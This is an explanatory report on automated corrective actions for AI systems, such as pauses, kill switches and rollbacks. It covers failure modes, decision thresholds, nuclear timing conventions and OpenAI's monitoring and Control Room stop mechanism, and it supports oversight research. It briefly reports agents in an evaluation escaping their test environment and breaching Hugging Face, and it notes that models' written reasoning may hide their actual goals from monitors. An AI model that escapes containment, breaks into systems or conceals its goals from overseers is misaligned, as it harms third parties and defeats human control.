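# Automated corrective actions on AI systems without expert review: failure modes and oversight

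## What counts as an automated corrective action

An automated corrective action is a step that software takes to stop, restrict, restore or repair an AI system without a qualified person approving it first. Examples include a filter that blocks a chatbot's reply, an emergency stop for an AI agent, and a pipeline that retrains a model when its accuracy drops. Operators install such software because AI systems are often too fast and too numerous for people to check. Since no qualified person has examined the fault before the software acts, a mistaken action takes effect as quickly as a sound one.

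Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software to finish a task, to handle refund requests. The agent processes 10,000 requests a day, one run per request, and can make payments of up to $200 without approval. A second model, the monitor, reads every run as it happens. In one run, the agent starts a third payment on the same order. The monitor flags it, and two seconds later the trigger, the rule that turns a monitor's reading into an action, pauses the run. A refunds specialist could tell whether the third payment was a fault or simply the refund for the last of three returned items, but she doesn't open the case until twenty minutes later.

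A corrective action counts as automated here if no expert approved that particular action. The engineer who wrote the trigger, perhaps months before, approved a whole class of pauses but never saw this order or this customer. Approval also counts only if the person giving it can use their own judgement. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some systems include people only as a formality, with no room for their own judgement. If a clerk who cannot see the order history confirms every pause with a click, the pauses still happen without expert review.

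### The corrective loop

The pause comes in the middle of a longer sequence. Software or a person has to detect a problem, diagnose it, choose a response, carry it out, check that it worked and restore the service.

In the refund case, the monitor detects the fault. Customers who complain and staff who read samples can also detect faults, but at 10,000 runs a day they will miss most of them or see them late. Diagnosis is harder. The agent may have misread the order, a customer may have talked it into paying again, or the payment service may have failed to confirm an earlier transfer, so that the agent retried. The flag looks the same in each case, but the specialist would treat each one differently. A person can then choose, approve or veto the response, and can also carry it out by closing the run from a console. Afterwards, the specialist or a script has to check that the run stopped and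 that the third payment did not go out. Restoring service means releasing the run or finishing the refund by hand, and lifting any restriction left by the pause.

Automated responses in published practice tend to act before the fault is diagnosed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and sorted the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. People do most of the defining, such as choosing what to measure. Software does most of the detecting and sends the alerts, and people then analyse logs and traces, largely by hand. The automatic responses usually run a remedy chosen in advance, whatever the cause, so an automated loop can go straight from detection to action, with diagnosis following while the action is already in force. The six stages end at the response,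 though Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring afterwards whether the problem went away, how long recovery took and whether the fault came back.

An automated correction sometimes differs from an ordinary one only in how the decision is made. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central stop switch for its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the engine running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that either a person or a monitoring system can order the stop, after which Control Room denies further requests. The mechanism is the same either way, but the stop counts as an automated corrective action only when the monitoring system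 orders it and no qualified person has confirmed the order.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start at the order to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop the job. The job's own code may also keep running after the stop, without new model output. That would matter a good deal for an agent like the refund agent, because a payment order already in a queue needs no further model output.

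### The range of actions

From mildest to strongest, roughly, software can do the following to the refund agent:

| Action | What the software does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Block one output | Withholds the third payment order | The run, in which the agent may try again |
| Withdraw a permission | Removes the agent's right to pay, so that it can only draft refunds | Conversations with customers; staff pay by hand |
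| Pause a run | Freezes one run and keeps its state | All other runs |
| Switch to a fallback | Sends requests to a simpler or more restricted system | Refunds, probably with more cases left for staff |
| Roll back | Reinstates last week's version of the agent | Refunds, without the week's improvements |
| Terminate | Ends the run for good | All other runs; this customer starts again |
| Retrain or edit the model | Changes the learned numbers inside the model | Refunds, from a model that now behaves differently |

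The order is rough because an action's strength depends on both how much of the service it affects and how hard it is to undo. Terminating one run affects one customer, while a rollback can change how the agent treats all 10,000 customers a day. A mistaken pause mostly causes delay, but a mistaken termination may also discard half-finished work. Retraining and editing come last because they alter the model itself and can change how the agent handles requests unrelated to the fault.

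Some actions target the agent's surroundings. Naveed and colleagues want future tools to match responses to diagnosed causes, and the responses they list include isolating a data source and rerouting traffic. Other actions switch to a fallback, which need not be software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic AI developer, pieced together from public documents, that can fall back to a weaker but trusted model or to a process led by people when confidence in the main system drops.

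### What falls outside the definition

The refund agent's $200 limit is prevention, because it applies to every payment, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and works without a monitor. Blocking a single output is a less clear case, but it counts as corrective because the software is responding to a fault it found in something the model had already produced. One could also call the block preventive, since the bad payment never goes through.

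An alarm that only informs people is also not a corrective action. When classifying their sources, Naveed and colleagues likewise counted a technique as a response only if it changed the system or started a change, so an alert alone did not qualify. A single product can both raise alarms and take corrective action. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes monitoring models at OpenAI that either raise an alert or pause the task directly, depending on the risk. Changing the risk threshold for a pause turns alarms into corrective actions, or the reverse, without any change to the stop mechanism.

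Corrections that wait for a qualified person's approval also don't count as automated, even if software does everything else. But if the refund system asks the specialist for permission and pauses the run anyway when she hasn't replied within a minute, every pause she didn't answer was automatic, and on a busy afternoon that could be nearly all of them.

Repairs that AI agents make to ordinary software are a related subject but fall outside the definition. An agent that restarts a crashed web server performs a correction, but on conventional software rather than an AI system. If the same agent restarts or reconfigures the refund agent, that action counts.

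### Oversight, control and the timing of review

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that writers on AI governance often use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures applied before or during operation, such as fixed limits, shutdown procedures, and human decisions in real time. Oversight takes place either at the level of policy and management or after the event. It is used to find failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight that aims to prevent harm still has to work through some form of control, because noticing a bad payment does not stop it.

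On that account, the automatic pause is control, and the specialist's look at the case twenty minutes later is oversight. But the labels depend on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, who is a human in the loop if the system includes the inspector but an outside overseer if the system is only the line. Similarly, one can describe the refund monitor as part of the refund service or as a separate watcher that steps in after the agent has erred. Manheim and Homewood grant that management chooses the description, and add that the choice can change how people run the system. A company that classifies the monitor as "oversight" may conclude that it has taken care of supervision and leave the monitor itself unsupervised.

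An expert who reviews a pause before it takes effect can stop a mistaken one from affecting customers, but a faulty payment run may continue while she decides. Reviewing the pause afterwards avoids that delay, but it helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and someone can still undo it, as banks do when they reverse a fraudulent transaction they caught late. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistaken pause would do compared with a late one.

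When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If specialists review half of all pauses, recognise 80 percent of the mistaken ones they see and can correct 90 percent of those, they repair 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36 percent, of the mistaken pauses. This assumes that the half they review resembles the rest. Reviewing every pause would raise the figure to only 72 percent.

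### Four ways a corrective action can be unsafe

Engineers can use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to work out how a command meant for safety can do harm. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Hazards need not involve injury. An analyst can include lost money or lost service, so the method applies to a refund desk as well as an aircraft.

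Their running example is an airliner's automatic brake. Braking is right after landing and dangerous during a normal take-off, so nobody can call the command safe or unsafe without knowing the context. They distinguish four cases, and the pause on the refund agent can go wrong in each:

- **Not given when needed.** The agent pays the same claim three times, the monitor raises no flag, and the run carries on.
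- **Given when harmful.** The trigger pauses a run in which the customer really did return three items and needs the money.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The pause arrives after the third payment has left the account.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** The pause lapses after ten minutes, before the specialist has looked, and the wrongful payment goes through.

The last case applies only to actions that have a duration. Carlucci and colleagues applied the four types to an AI coding agent, starting with an engineer's command to kill one running copy of it. The engineer may fail to give the command when the model has stopped responding, or give it when the model is working normally. The command may also come too late, after the model has refused several instructions, or too early, before anyone can be sure the model is unresponsive. They left the fourth column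 empty, presumably because a kill is instantaneous. They also left it empty for permission changes, which seems more debatable because a restriction lasts until someone lifts it. One can treat lifting it as a separate command, but that command then needs its own check against the four types.

The analysis examines the late stop most closely. In one scenario, the safety team correctly concludes that it should kill the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning signal sits in a queue. No component has failed in either scenario. An automatic trigger would shorten the first delay but not the second.

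STPA assumes the worst case, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a later safeguard could catch it. A wrongful pause, for example, still counts as unsafe when the specialist reviews it afterward. The method does not estimate how often any of this happens. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards, saying that the operational data they would need are not public.

### How common automatic responses are

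Naveed and colleagues come closest to counting automated corrective actions, though they counted publications, not running systems. They found mainly two kinds of automatic response, guardrails and automated retraining. Guardrails block, mask or rewrite outputs that break a rule. They act without a person and appear mostly in work on generative AI. Automated retraining sometimes involves a person and appears mostly in work on older kinds of machine learning. Both get less coverage in the sources than thresholds and alerts do. The review includes rollback and fallback models in its proposals for future tools, but not in its classification of existing responses. That probably understates their use in practice, because an operations team can roll back a bad release without anyone writing it up as machine-learning monitoring.

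There is little evidence that these monitoring approaches work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are the websites of monitoring tools. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Operators' figures would help settle that question, but CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops followed a false alert.

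## When a system may act without waiting for a person

With so little operating data to go on, whoever sets a trigger has to judge in advance whether the software should act alone or wait for a person. The argument for acting alone has four premises:

1. Harm grows faster than people can respond.
2. The flag is reliable enough.
3. A needless action is cheap and reversible.
4. A person given the time would not decide much better.

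An operator doesn't have to be equally sure of all four. A mediocre flag is enough to justify an automatic pause if the pause would disrupt very little. When the harm develops slowly, there is time for someone to read even an excellent flag before the system acts on it.

### Objections to the premises

If a specialist takes twenty minutes to open the case, a refund agent that repeats a $200 payment every minute will have paid out about $4,000. Other agents can do more damage in that time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes groups of agents that find gaps in security controls "with machine speed and comprehensiveness".

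The history of that incident doesn't fit the premise about speed well, though. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI that its agents had first crossed the boundary to the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Digital Trends dates the discovery of the attack to 19 July, 22 days after the 27 June flag. People had time to respond to the early signs but didn't. An automatic pause on 27 June might well have helped, but mainly because nobody paused the evaluations at all, rather than because it would have happened a few minutes sooner.

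Speed is a reason to act automatically mostly when harm builds quickly and continues after it is flagged. If an agent is slightly too generous with every refund, the harm builds slowly enough to wait for a person. A single wrong payment goes through in a second, so only a block beforehand could have stopped it.

It can be hard to establish whether flags are reliable enough to act on. After the incident, OpenAI ran its auto-review model, which checks an agent's requests for elevated permissions before they go through, on records of the runs involved. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This result indicates how often the model misses dangerous actions, but an operator who wants to act on flags also needs to know what share of them are wrong. That share depends partly on how rare real faults are, and a test on bad runs alone cannot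 show it. Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning have a further weakness. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research in which that reasoning did not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designs its training to keep models from learning to lie in their written reasoning.

A system can also take the wrong action after correctly flagging a problem. If the agent paid twice because the payment service failed to confirm the first transfer, rolling the agent back to last week's version will not reverse the extra payment or fix the payment service.

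The premise about harm combines two separate properties, how little damage an action does and how easily someone can undo it. The specialist can lift a pause in seconds, but a customer who needed the money that afternoon has still gone without it. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from cloud software, where restarting a service can corrupt work in progress and rolling back a healthy copy can cut capacity just as demand rises. Two repairs that are equally likely to work can also differ greatly in how much harm a mistake does. In the paper's example, both might have a 70 percent chance of success, but restarting a database scores 0.70 for how far its effects spread and 0.25 for how easily someone can undo it, on scales from 0 to 1. Clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) scores 0.10 and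 0.98.

Some evidence suggests that extra time improves human judgement less than one would hope. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. People working with automated systems tend not to examine the available data thoroughly and sometimes misread it, and they take over more slowly when they have other tasks. Reviewers may also start approving by habit. But most of this research concerns the control of complex technical systems, often in emergencies, and Vu and colleagues question how far it applies to office work. A refunds specialist can get information the monitor lacks, for example by ringing the warehouse to ask whether three items came back. Extra time is more likely to add little if she only rereads the transcript the monitor has already processed.

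### Comparing a person with a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It works much like signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The calculation uses the probability of a miss and of a false alarm for the person and for the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. The option with the higher expected value is chosen.

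With those quantities, the machine does better when

q × (mh − ma) × M > (1 − q) × (fa − fh) × F

Here q is the prior probability of a failure, mh and ma are the miss rates of the human and the automation, and fh and fa are their false-alarm rates. M is how much worse a miss is than a catch, and F is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing. The left side is the benefit of the automation's fewer misses, and the right side is the harm from its additional false alarms.

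Suppose a piece of equipment has failed at one check in a hundred. A person misses 20 percent of the failures and a machine misses 5 percent, but the machine raises a false alarm on 4 percent of the checks when the equipment is working, compared with 1 percent for the person. If a miss costs $6,000 and a false alarm $1,000, using the machine saves 0.01 × 0.15 × $6,000 = $9 per check in misses but adds 0.99 × 0.03 × $1,000 = $29.70 in false alarms. The person is therefore the better choice, even though the machine catches more failures. The machine would be the better choice if a false alarm cost less than about $303.

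Sheridan and Parasuraman assume that the costs, the benefits and the prior probability are the same whether a person or a machine does the job. This assumption fails when harm builds up by the minute, because a correct response after half an hour is worth less than the same response after half a minute. The comparison then has to include how long each takes to respond.

### A rule for acting at once

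Suppose the monitor has already raised a flag. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, L the harm per minute while a real fault continues, Th and Ta the human and automatic response times in minutes, and C the cost of a needless action. There are two options:

| | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | L × Ta | C |
| Wait for a person who decides correctly | L × Th | 0 |

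When the flag is right, someone or something has to stop the run in either case, so the cost of a justified stop drops out of the comparison. Weighting the columns by p and 1 − p, acting at once is cheaper when

p × L × (Th − Ta) > (1 − p) × C

or, solved for p, when p exceeds C / (C + L × (Th − Ta)).

Suppose the refund agent makes one wrong $200 payment a minute, so L is $200. The specialist opens the case after twenty minutes and needs roughly another ten to decide, so Th is 30. Detecting the fault and pausing the agent take half a minute in total, so Ta is 0.5. If the flag is right, pausing the agent without waiting for the specialist saves $200 × (30 − 0.5) = $5,900.

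Now suppose the software pauses the whole agent because it can't tell how many runs have the fault. In half an hour the agent would have handled about 208 requests. Delay and extra staff time cost just under $5 per request, so a needless pause costs about $1,000. The pause is justified when p is above 1,000 / 6,900, or 14.5 percent. If six flags in seven are false, p is 14.3 percent, just below that threshold. An action that costs $50,000 when needless, such as a rollback that mishandles refunds for several days, needs a p above 50,000 / 55,900, or 89.4 percent. It could therefore be reasonable to let the same monitor pause the agent but not roll it back.

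The faster a person can respond, the more certain a system should be before it acts alone. If the specialist could decide within five minutes, waiting for her would cost only $900 more than acting at once, and the $1,000 pause would be justified only if p were above 52.6 percent. A retailer can therefore reduce its need for automatic pauses by hiring someone to watch the queue.

The formula also assumes that harm accrues at a constant rate. If the agent can pay at most three times on one order, the loss is capped at $600, an automatic pause saves about $500 of it, and the threshold for the $1,000 pause rises to 66.7 percent. If harm spreads, the threshold falls. With the rate of loss doubling every five minutes, waiting half an hour would cost almost $91,000 more than acting at once, and the threshold for the $50,000 action would fall to 35.5 percent.

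It also assumes that the specialist always decides correctly. This is fairly harmless for a temporary pause, because she reviews the case under both arrangements, and if she makes the same mistakes under both, they cancel out. They don't cancel out for a final action such as termination. If she would have wrongly terminated 30 percent of the healthy runs herself, automatic termination adds only 70 percent of C, and with C at $1,000 the threshold falls from 14.5 to 10.6 percent. It falls further if she would also have let some real faults continue.

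The cost estimates may be the weakest part. A retailer that knows only that a needless action costs between $1,000 and $50,000 gets a threshold between 14.5 and 89.4 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful. Expected value can also mislead when one possible outcome is ruinous, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some other criteria.

### The thirty-minute convention in nuclear plants

Designers of nuclear plants cannot do this calculation during an accident, so they decide beforehand which actions to automate, largely by using a fixed time interval. In a safety analysis, they may take "credit" for an operator's action, meaning that they count on it to limit the accident, only if the operator would have enough time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) contained time tests for separating the actions that operators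 may perform from those that need automatic protection. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on the standard's revision, describes the tests as simple timing requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time that manual actions need.

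Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than thirty minutes. The automatic systems should also be able to cope without human help for about thirty minutes. The guide quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks for automatic action wherever a fault needs a prompt and reliable response, and allows manual action where there is enough time between detection and response. The agency's example minimums are thirty minutes for actions in the control room and sixty for actions elsewhere on the plant.

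Regulators differ on when the half hour starts. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that starts the accident, and ONR counts from when the operator gets a signal. If a fault begins at noon and the alarm sounds at 12:10, the half hour ends at 12:30 for the association and at 12:40 for ONR.

The thirty minutes is what ONR calls a design principle, not a measurement of how long people take. ONR explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault begins, when they are stressed and face a mass of alarms but don't yet understand the situation. The risk of error falls as they get more time. This supports the premise about human judgement, but only for the first minutes. Designers must still estimate the real time for each task. If operators would need 40 minutes to diagnose a fault and plan a response, designers may count on their action only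 from minute 40, and the operators must finish it before the last moment at which the safety system can still work.

Some actions can have a shorter limit. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already watching the load and faces few possible faults, and whose safe response is always to stop. A clerk watching a single refund run with a stop button is in a similar position, but a specialist responsible for 10,000 runs is much more like the control-room operator.

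In plant design, operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch it off while it is working correctly and the signal that triggers it persists. Moving a task from machine back to human also needs scrutiny. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that may call for a human-factors review.

Only some of this carries over to AI agents. Plant engineers list the possible faults and model how each would develop, so they can calculate a deadline. They also know what condition they want the plant to reach. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent with open-ended tasks, and L may be a guess. Forbidding staff to override an active signal would also be risky with a learned monitor, which might keep the signal active indefinitely if it misclassified a refund run. But measuring human response times,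 and starting the clock when a person learns of the fault, would work just as well for a refund desk.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted an arrangement between human approval and automation, also with a thirty-minute limit. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes after the monitoring finds something concerning.

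If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within thirty minutes that the flag is false. If they are still unsure by then, they should therefore pause it, whereas an ordinary approval procedure would let it continue.

Nuclear plant designers assign the first thirty minutes to automatic systems because people are most likely to err then. OpenAI instead gives its staff thirty minutes to show that nothing is wrong, and the activity can continue during that time. OpenAI's two thirty-minute intervals, if both are used in full, put an hour between the first sign of a problem and the pause. A refund agent losing $200 a minute would lose $12,000 in that hour.

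If "conclusively" in this rule means 95 percent certainty that a flag is false, staff must pause whenever p is above 5 percent. By the formula for acting at once, that makes sense if the harm a pause would prevent is at least 19 times the harm a needless pause would do. That ratio seems plausible for a suspected break-out by a model with strong hacking skills, but not for a flag about refunds.

As OpenAI describes it, people carry out the pause, so it is not an automated corrective action. The rule works only if someone on call answers the page and is willing to halt a colleague's training run. Software that paused the activity when the thirty minutes ran out would remove that weakness, but it would also stop work whenever staff could not clear a false flag in time.

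The monitoring covers all training by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output, though this varies widely between workloads. The formula leaves this cost out because an operator pays it every day, whether or not anything goes wrong. At the same rate, a retailer whose agent used $1,000 of computing a day would pay about $200 a day for monitoring, which would have to prevent at least that much in losses to pay for itself.

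OpenAI told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the end goal is graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. Control Room, announced two months later, already accepts stop orders from monitoring systems.

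Outsiders can't yet judge whether severe cases warrant letting a system act without waiting for a person, because they don't know how often the highest-priority alerts are false or how long staff take to clear them. Logs of past incidents would give at least some idea of the response times, but Rep. Greg Casar complains in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company released the logs he had asked for.

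### Two experiments on automatic repair

Two experiments from 2026 vary how much repair software may do alone. The software repairs ordinary cloud applications, not AI models, so the numbers don't transfer to agents. The experiments are still useful because the software must also either act or hand the case to a person.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, a gate between a language model that proposes repairs and the application that needs them. The model must choose from five types of action. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simplified replica of the application and estimates its "blast radius", which is the harm to connected services, weighted by how much traffic they carry. It then calculates a score:

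rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the blast radius of the proposal, and Bmax is the largest blast radius among all proposals for the current incident. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how easily an operator can undo that type of action. It is 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, 0.45 for limiting the rate of requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining a service and 0.10 for a restart. Proposals that score at least 0.6, the default threshold, go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a person.

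An action's score depends on what else the language model proposes. A restart with half the largest blast radius gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person reviews it. If the model adds a proposal twice as damaging as the previous worst, the same restart gets 0.775 and goes ahead unreviewed, although it is no safer than before. The score also covers only one part of the cost rule, the harm from a mistaken action, and leaves out the harm from waiting and the chance that the diagnosis is correct.

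Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network, repeating each 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a language model acting directly, a hand-written runbook that assigns a fixed repair to each fault, and a model restricted to the same five actions but without the replica. GuardedAct restored the application within five minutes in 87.4 percent of trials, compared with 64 percent for the model acting directly, 66 percent for the runbook and 78 percent for the restricted model. It degraded 5.2 percent of the previously unaffected services, compared with 25.6, 19.8 and 14.2 percent for the alternatives, in the same order. Testing on the replica added about eight seconds. GuardedAct passed 35 percent of its actions to people, while the alternatives passed on none, so its results include some human help.

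Changing the threshold is more informative, because it shows what each extra bit of review costs:

| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Actions passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | below 2% | 65% | 80% |

Most of the reduction in harm comes early, while people must still review less than a third of actions. Beyond that, the operator gives up a lot of recovery for a small gain in safety. I trust the shape of this curve more than its levels, partly because Cai and colleagues report a harm rate that doesn't match their 5.2 percent figure and don't define it separately. They also don't describe how quickly or how well the human operators decided, which any comparison with automatic action should include. The test covered one application and assumed that the diagnosis would identify the right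 service. If the diagnosis is wrong, a repair that looks safe on the replica can still go ahead on the wrong service.

Dai and colleagues designed software to repair as many incidents as possible while keeping the false remediation rate, which counts repairs that fail or make things worse, under a cap chosen by the operator. The software can also escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Before acting, it checks how far the effects would spread, how hard they would be to undo, and how much five prediction models disagree about the outcome. A bad result on any one of these checks rules out the action.

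They tested the new method on a demonstration train-booking application with 41 services and 11 types of fault. Its false remediation rate was 0.112, against 0.183 for a runbook, the 39 percent reduction they report. Repair success rose from 76.1 to 78.6 percent. But the runbook never escalates cases to a person, while the new method escalated 36.5 percent of its decisions. If the rate counts all decisions, as their formula suggests, a runbook that escalated the same share at random would have a rate of about 0.116. In a fairer test, which set several learned methods to escalate about 34 percent of cases each, the new method had a rate of 0.114, 17 percent lower than the best alternative's 0.138. That test did not include the runbook.

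The measured rate also exceeded the cap, reaching 0.112 with a cap of 0.10 and 0.078 with a cap of 0.05. Dai and colleagues call the cap a hard requirement but concede that their argument for it is not a formal guarantee. When they replaced 30 percent of the diagnoses with random ones, the rate rose to 0.151.

More human involvement had opposite effects in the two experiments. In GuardedAct, Cai and colleagues found that recovery fell from 94 to 65 percent as more actions went to people. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, tightening the cap from 0.20 to 0.05 raised escalation from 18.4 to 48.2 percent and success from 76.8 to 80.3 percent. The results probably differ because of the scoring. Cai and colleagues counted a recovery only if it came within five minutes, while Dai and colleagues counted any incident that a person resolved after escalation and described escalation as reliable.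 The apparent benefit of handing over a case therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the person's speed and competence, which neither experiment measured in real operators.

Dai and colleagues also made escalation depend on how busy the staff are. At a high workload (0.8 on their scale), the software escalated only 2.8 percent of decisions, compared with 7.2 percent under a fixed threshold. The cost rule partly supports this, since Th grows when people are busy. But a large outage makes both staff busy and diagnoses uncertain, so more unreviewed repairs could go ahead when p is lowest. Their software also chooses from a fixed list of 12 repairs and learned from the decisions of a simulated operator, so it has not been tested on repairs outside the list or on the habits of a real on-call team.

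## Stopping, falling back, rolling back and restarting

The formula for acting at once counts no harm after the software acts. That is roughly right for a paused refund run, but in other tasks, whether harm continues depends on the state in which the action leaves the system. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing further harm. A car parked at the roadside is in a safe state, but one that has stopped in the fast lane is not.

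Applying the definition requires specifying how long the system can remain in that condition and what counts as the system. A refund run can be paused for an afternoon but not for a month, since the retailer may owe the customer money. A safe state therefore has to stay safe at least until someone can take over. The system has to include whatever relies on the agent's work, because other software may keep using what the agent left behind when it stopped.

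### An agent halfway through a database migration

Suppose the retailer has a second agent move 400,000 orders from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each batch of orders, then deletes it from the old database. After 240,000 orders, the monitor flags a fault and the trigger stops the agent.

The refund agent still looks up orders in the old database, where 60 percent of them are now missing. If requests are spread evenly over the orders, it turns away about four customers a minute because it can't find their purchases. The migration agent has stopped but the harm keeps growing, so stopping it did not put the system in a safe state.

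Letting the agent carry on isn't clearly better. If the flag is right, the agent may be damaging orders as it copies them, and finishing the job would leave no good copy. It could finish only the current batch, but the orders would still be split between two databases. The retailer could instead pause both this agent and the refund agent. Customers would have to wait, at a cost of about $1,000 for the first half hour, but nothing would act on incomplete data, so this state would be safe for at least a few hours. A tested script could then move the orders back if the copies are sound.

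Most of this trouble arises because the agent deletes data as it goes. If it copies everything first, the old database can stay in use until someone has checked the new one, and a single step then switches every system over. A stop before the switch leaves the old database complete, and staff can discard the partial copy. Databases offer similar protection on a smaller scale through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. A migration that lasts for hours rarely fits into one transaction, partly because an open transaction can block other users. The person who plans the migration therefore has more influence over whether a stop will be safe than the person who writes the trigger.

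### Output, effects and undoing

"Stopping" an agent can mean that the model produces no more output, that nothing it started goes on to affect the world, or that someone has undone what it already did.

| Meaning of "stopped" | Refund agent | Migration agent |
|---|---|---|
| No more model output | The agent orders no further payments | The agent issues no further commands |
| No more effects | The payment service cancels orders still in its queue | Copying and deleting end, and no system uses the split data |
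| Past effects undone | The customer's bank returns the wrongful payments | All orders are back in the old database, intact |

An opinion piece in Gulf News discusses a similar payment case. After stopping an agent, a business still has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or possible to intercept. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo its changes to customer records. The piece warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

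Operators can stop some of the effects by cutting connections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting both network access and communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Cutting the link to the model stops new output, while cutting network access also stops leftover code from sending orders that the model wrote earlier. Neither step cancels an order that the payment service has already accepted.

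The NCSC also counts login keys and open sessions toward the damage an agent can do, and recommends credentials that expire quickly. If a credential still works after the agent is stopped, a leftover script could keep making payments in the agent's name.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room, OpenAI's stop switch for research jobs, works by cutting off a job's access to model output. Going by the descriptions from ETV Bharat and Raj (2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*), a job's code first registers under an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run, and receives an identifier. The code sends this identifier with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job is authorised. After a termination request, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine rejects the job's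 requests from the next check on. Because the identifier belongs to the job, one termination request covers all the models and engines the job uses.

OpenAI attributes the maximum delay of 35 seconds to a caching layer, which it needs to handle the volume of requests. The cache briefly stores a recent permission so the engine doesn't have to fetch it again for each request. If a job sends an engine 100 requests a second, a permission that lasts 35 seconds replaces 3,500 checks with one. However, the engine may keep serving a terminated job until the stored permission expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would require either far more checks or a way to cancel stored permissions immediately.

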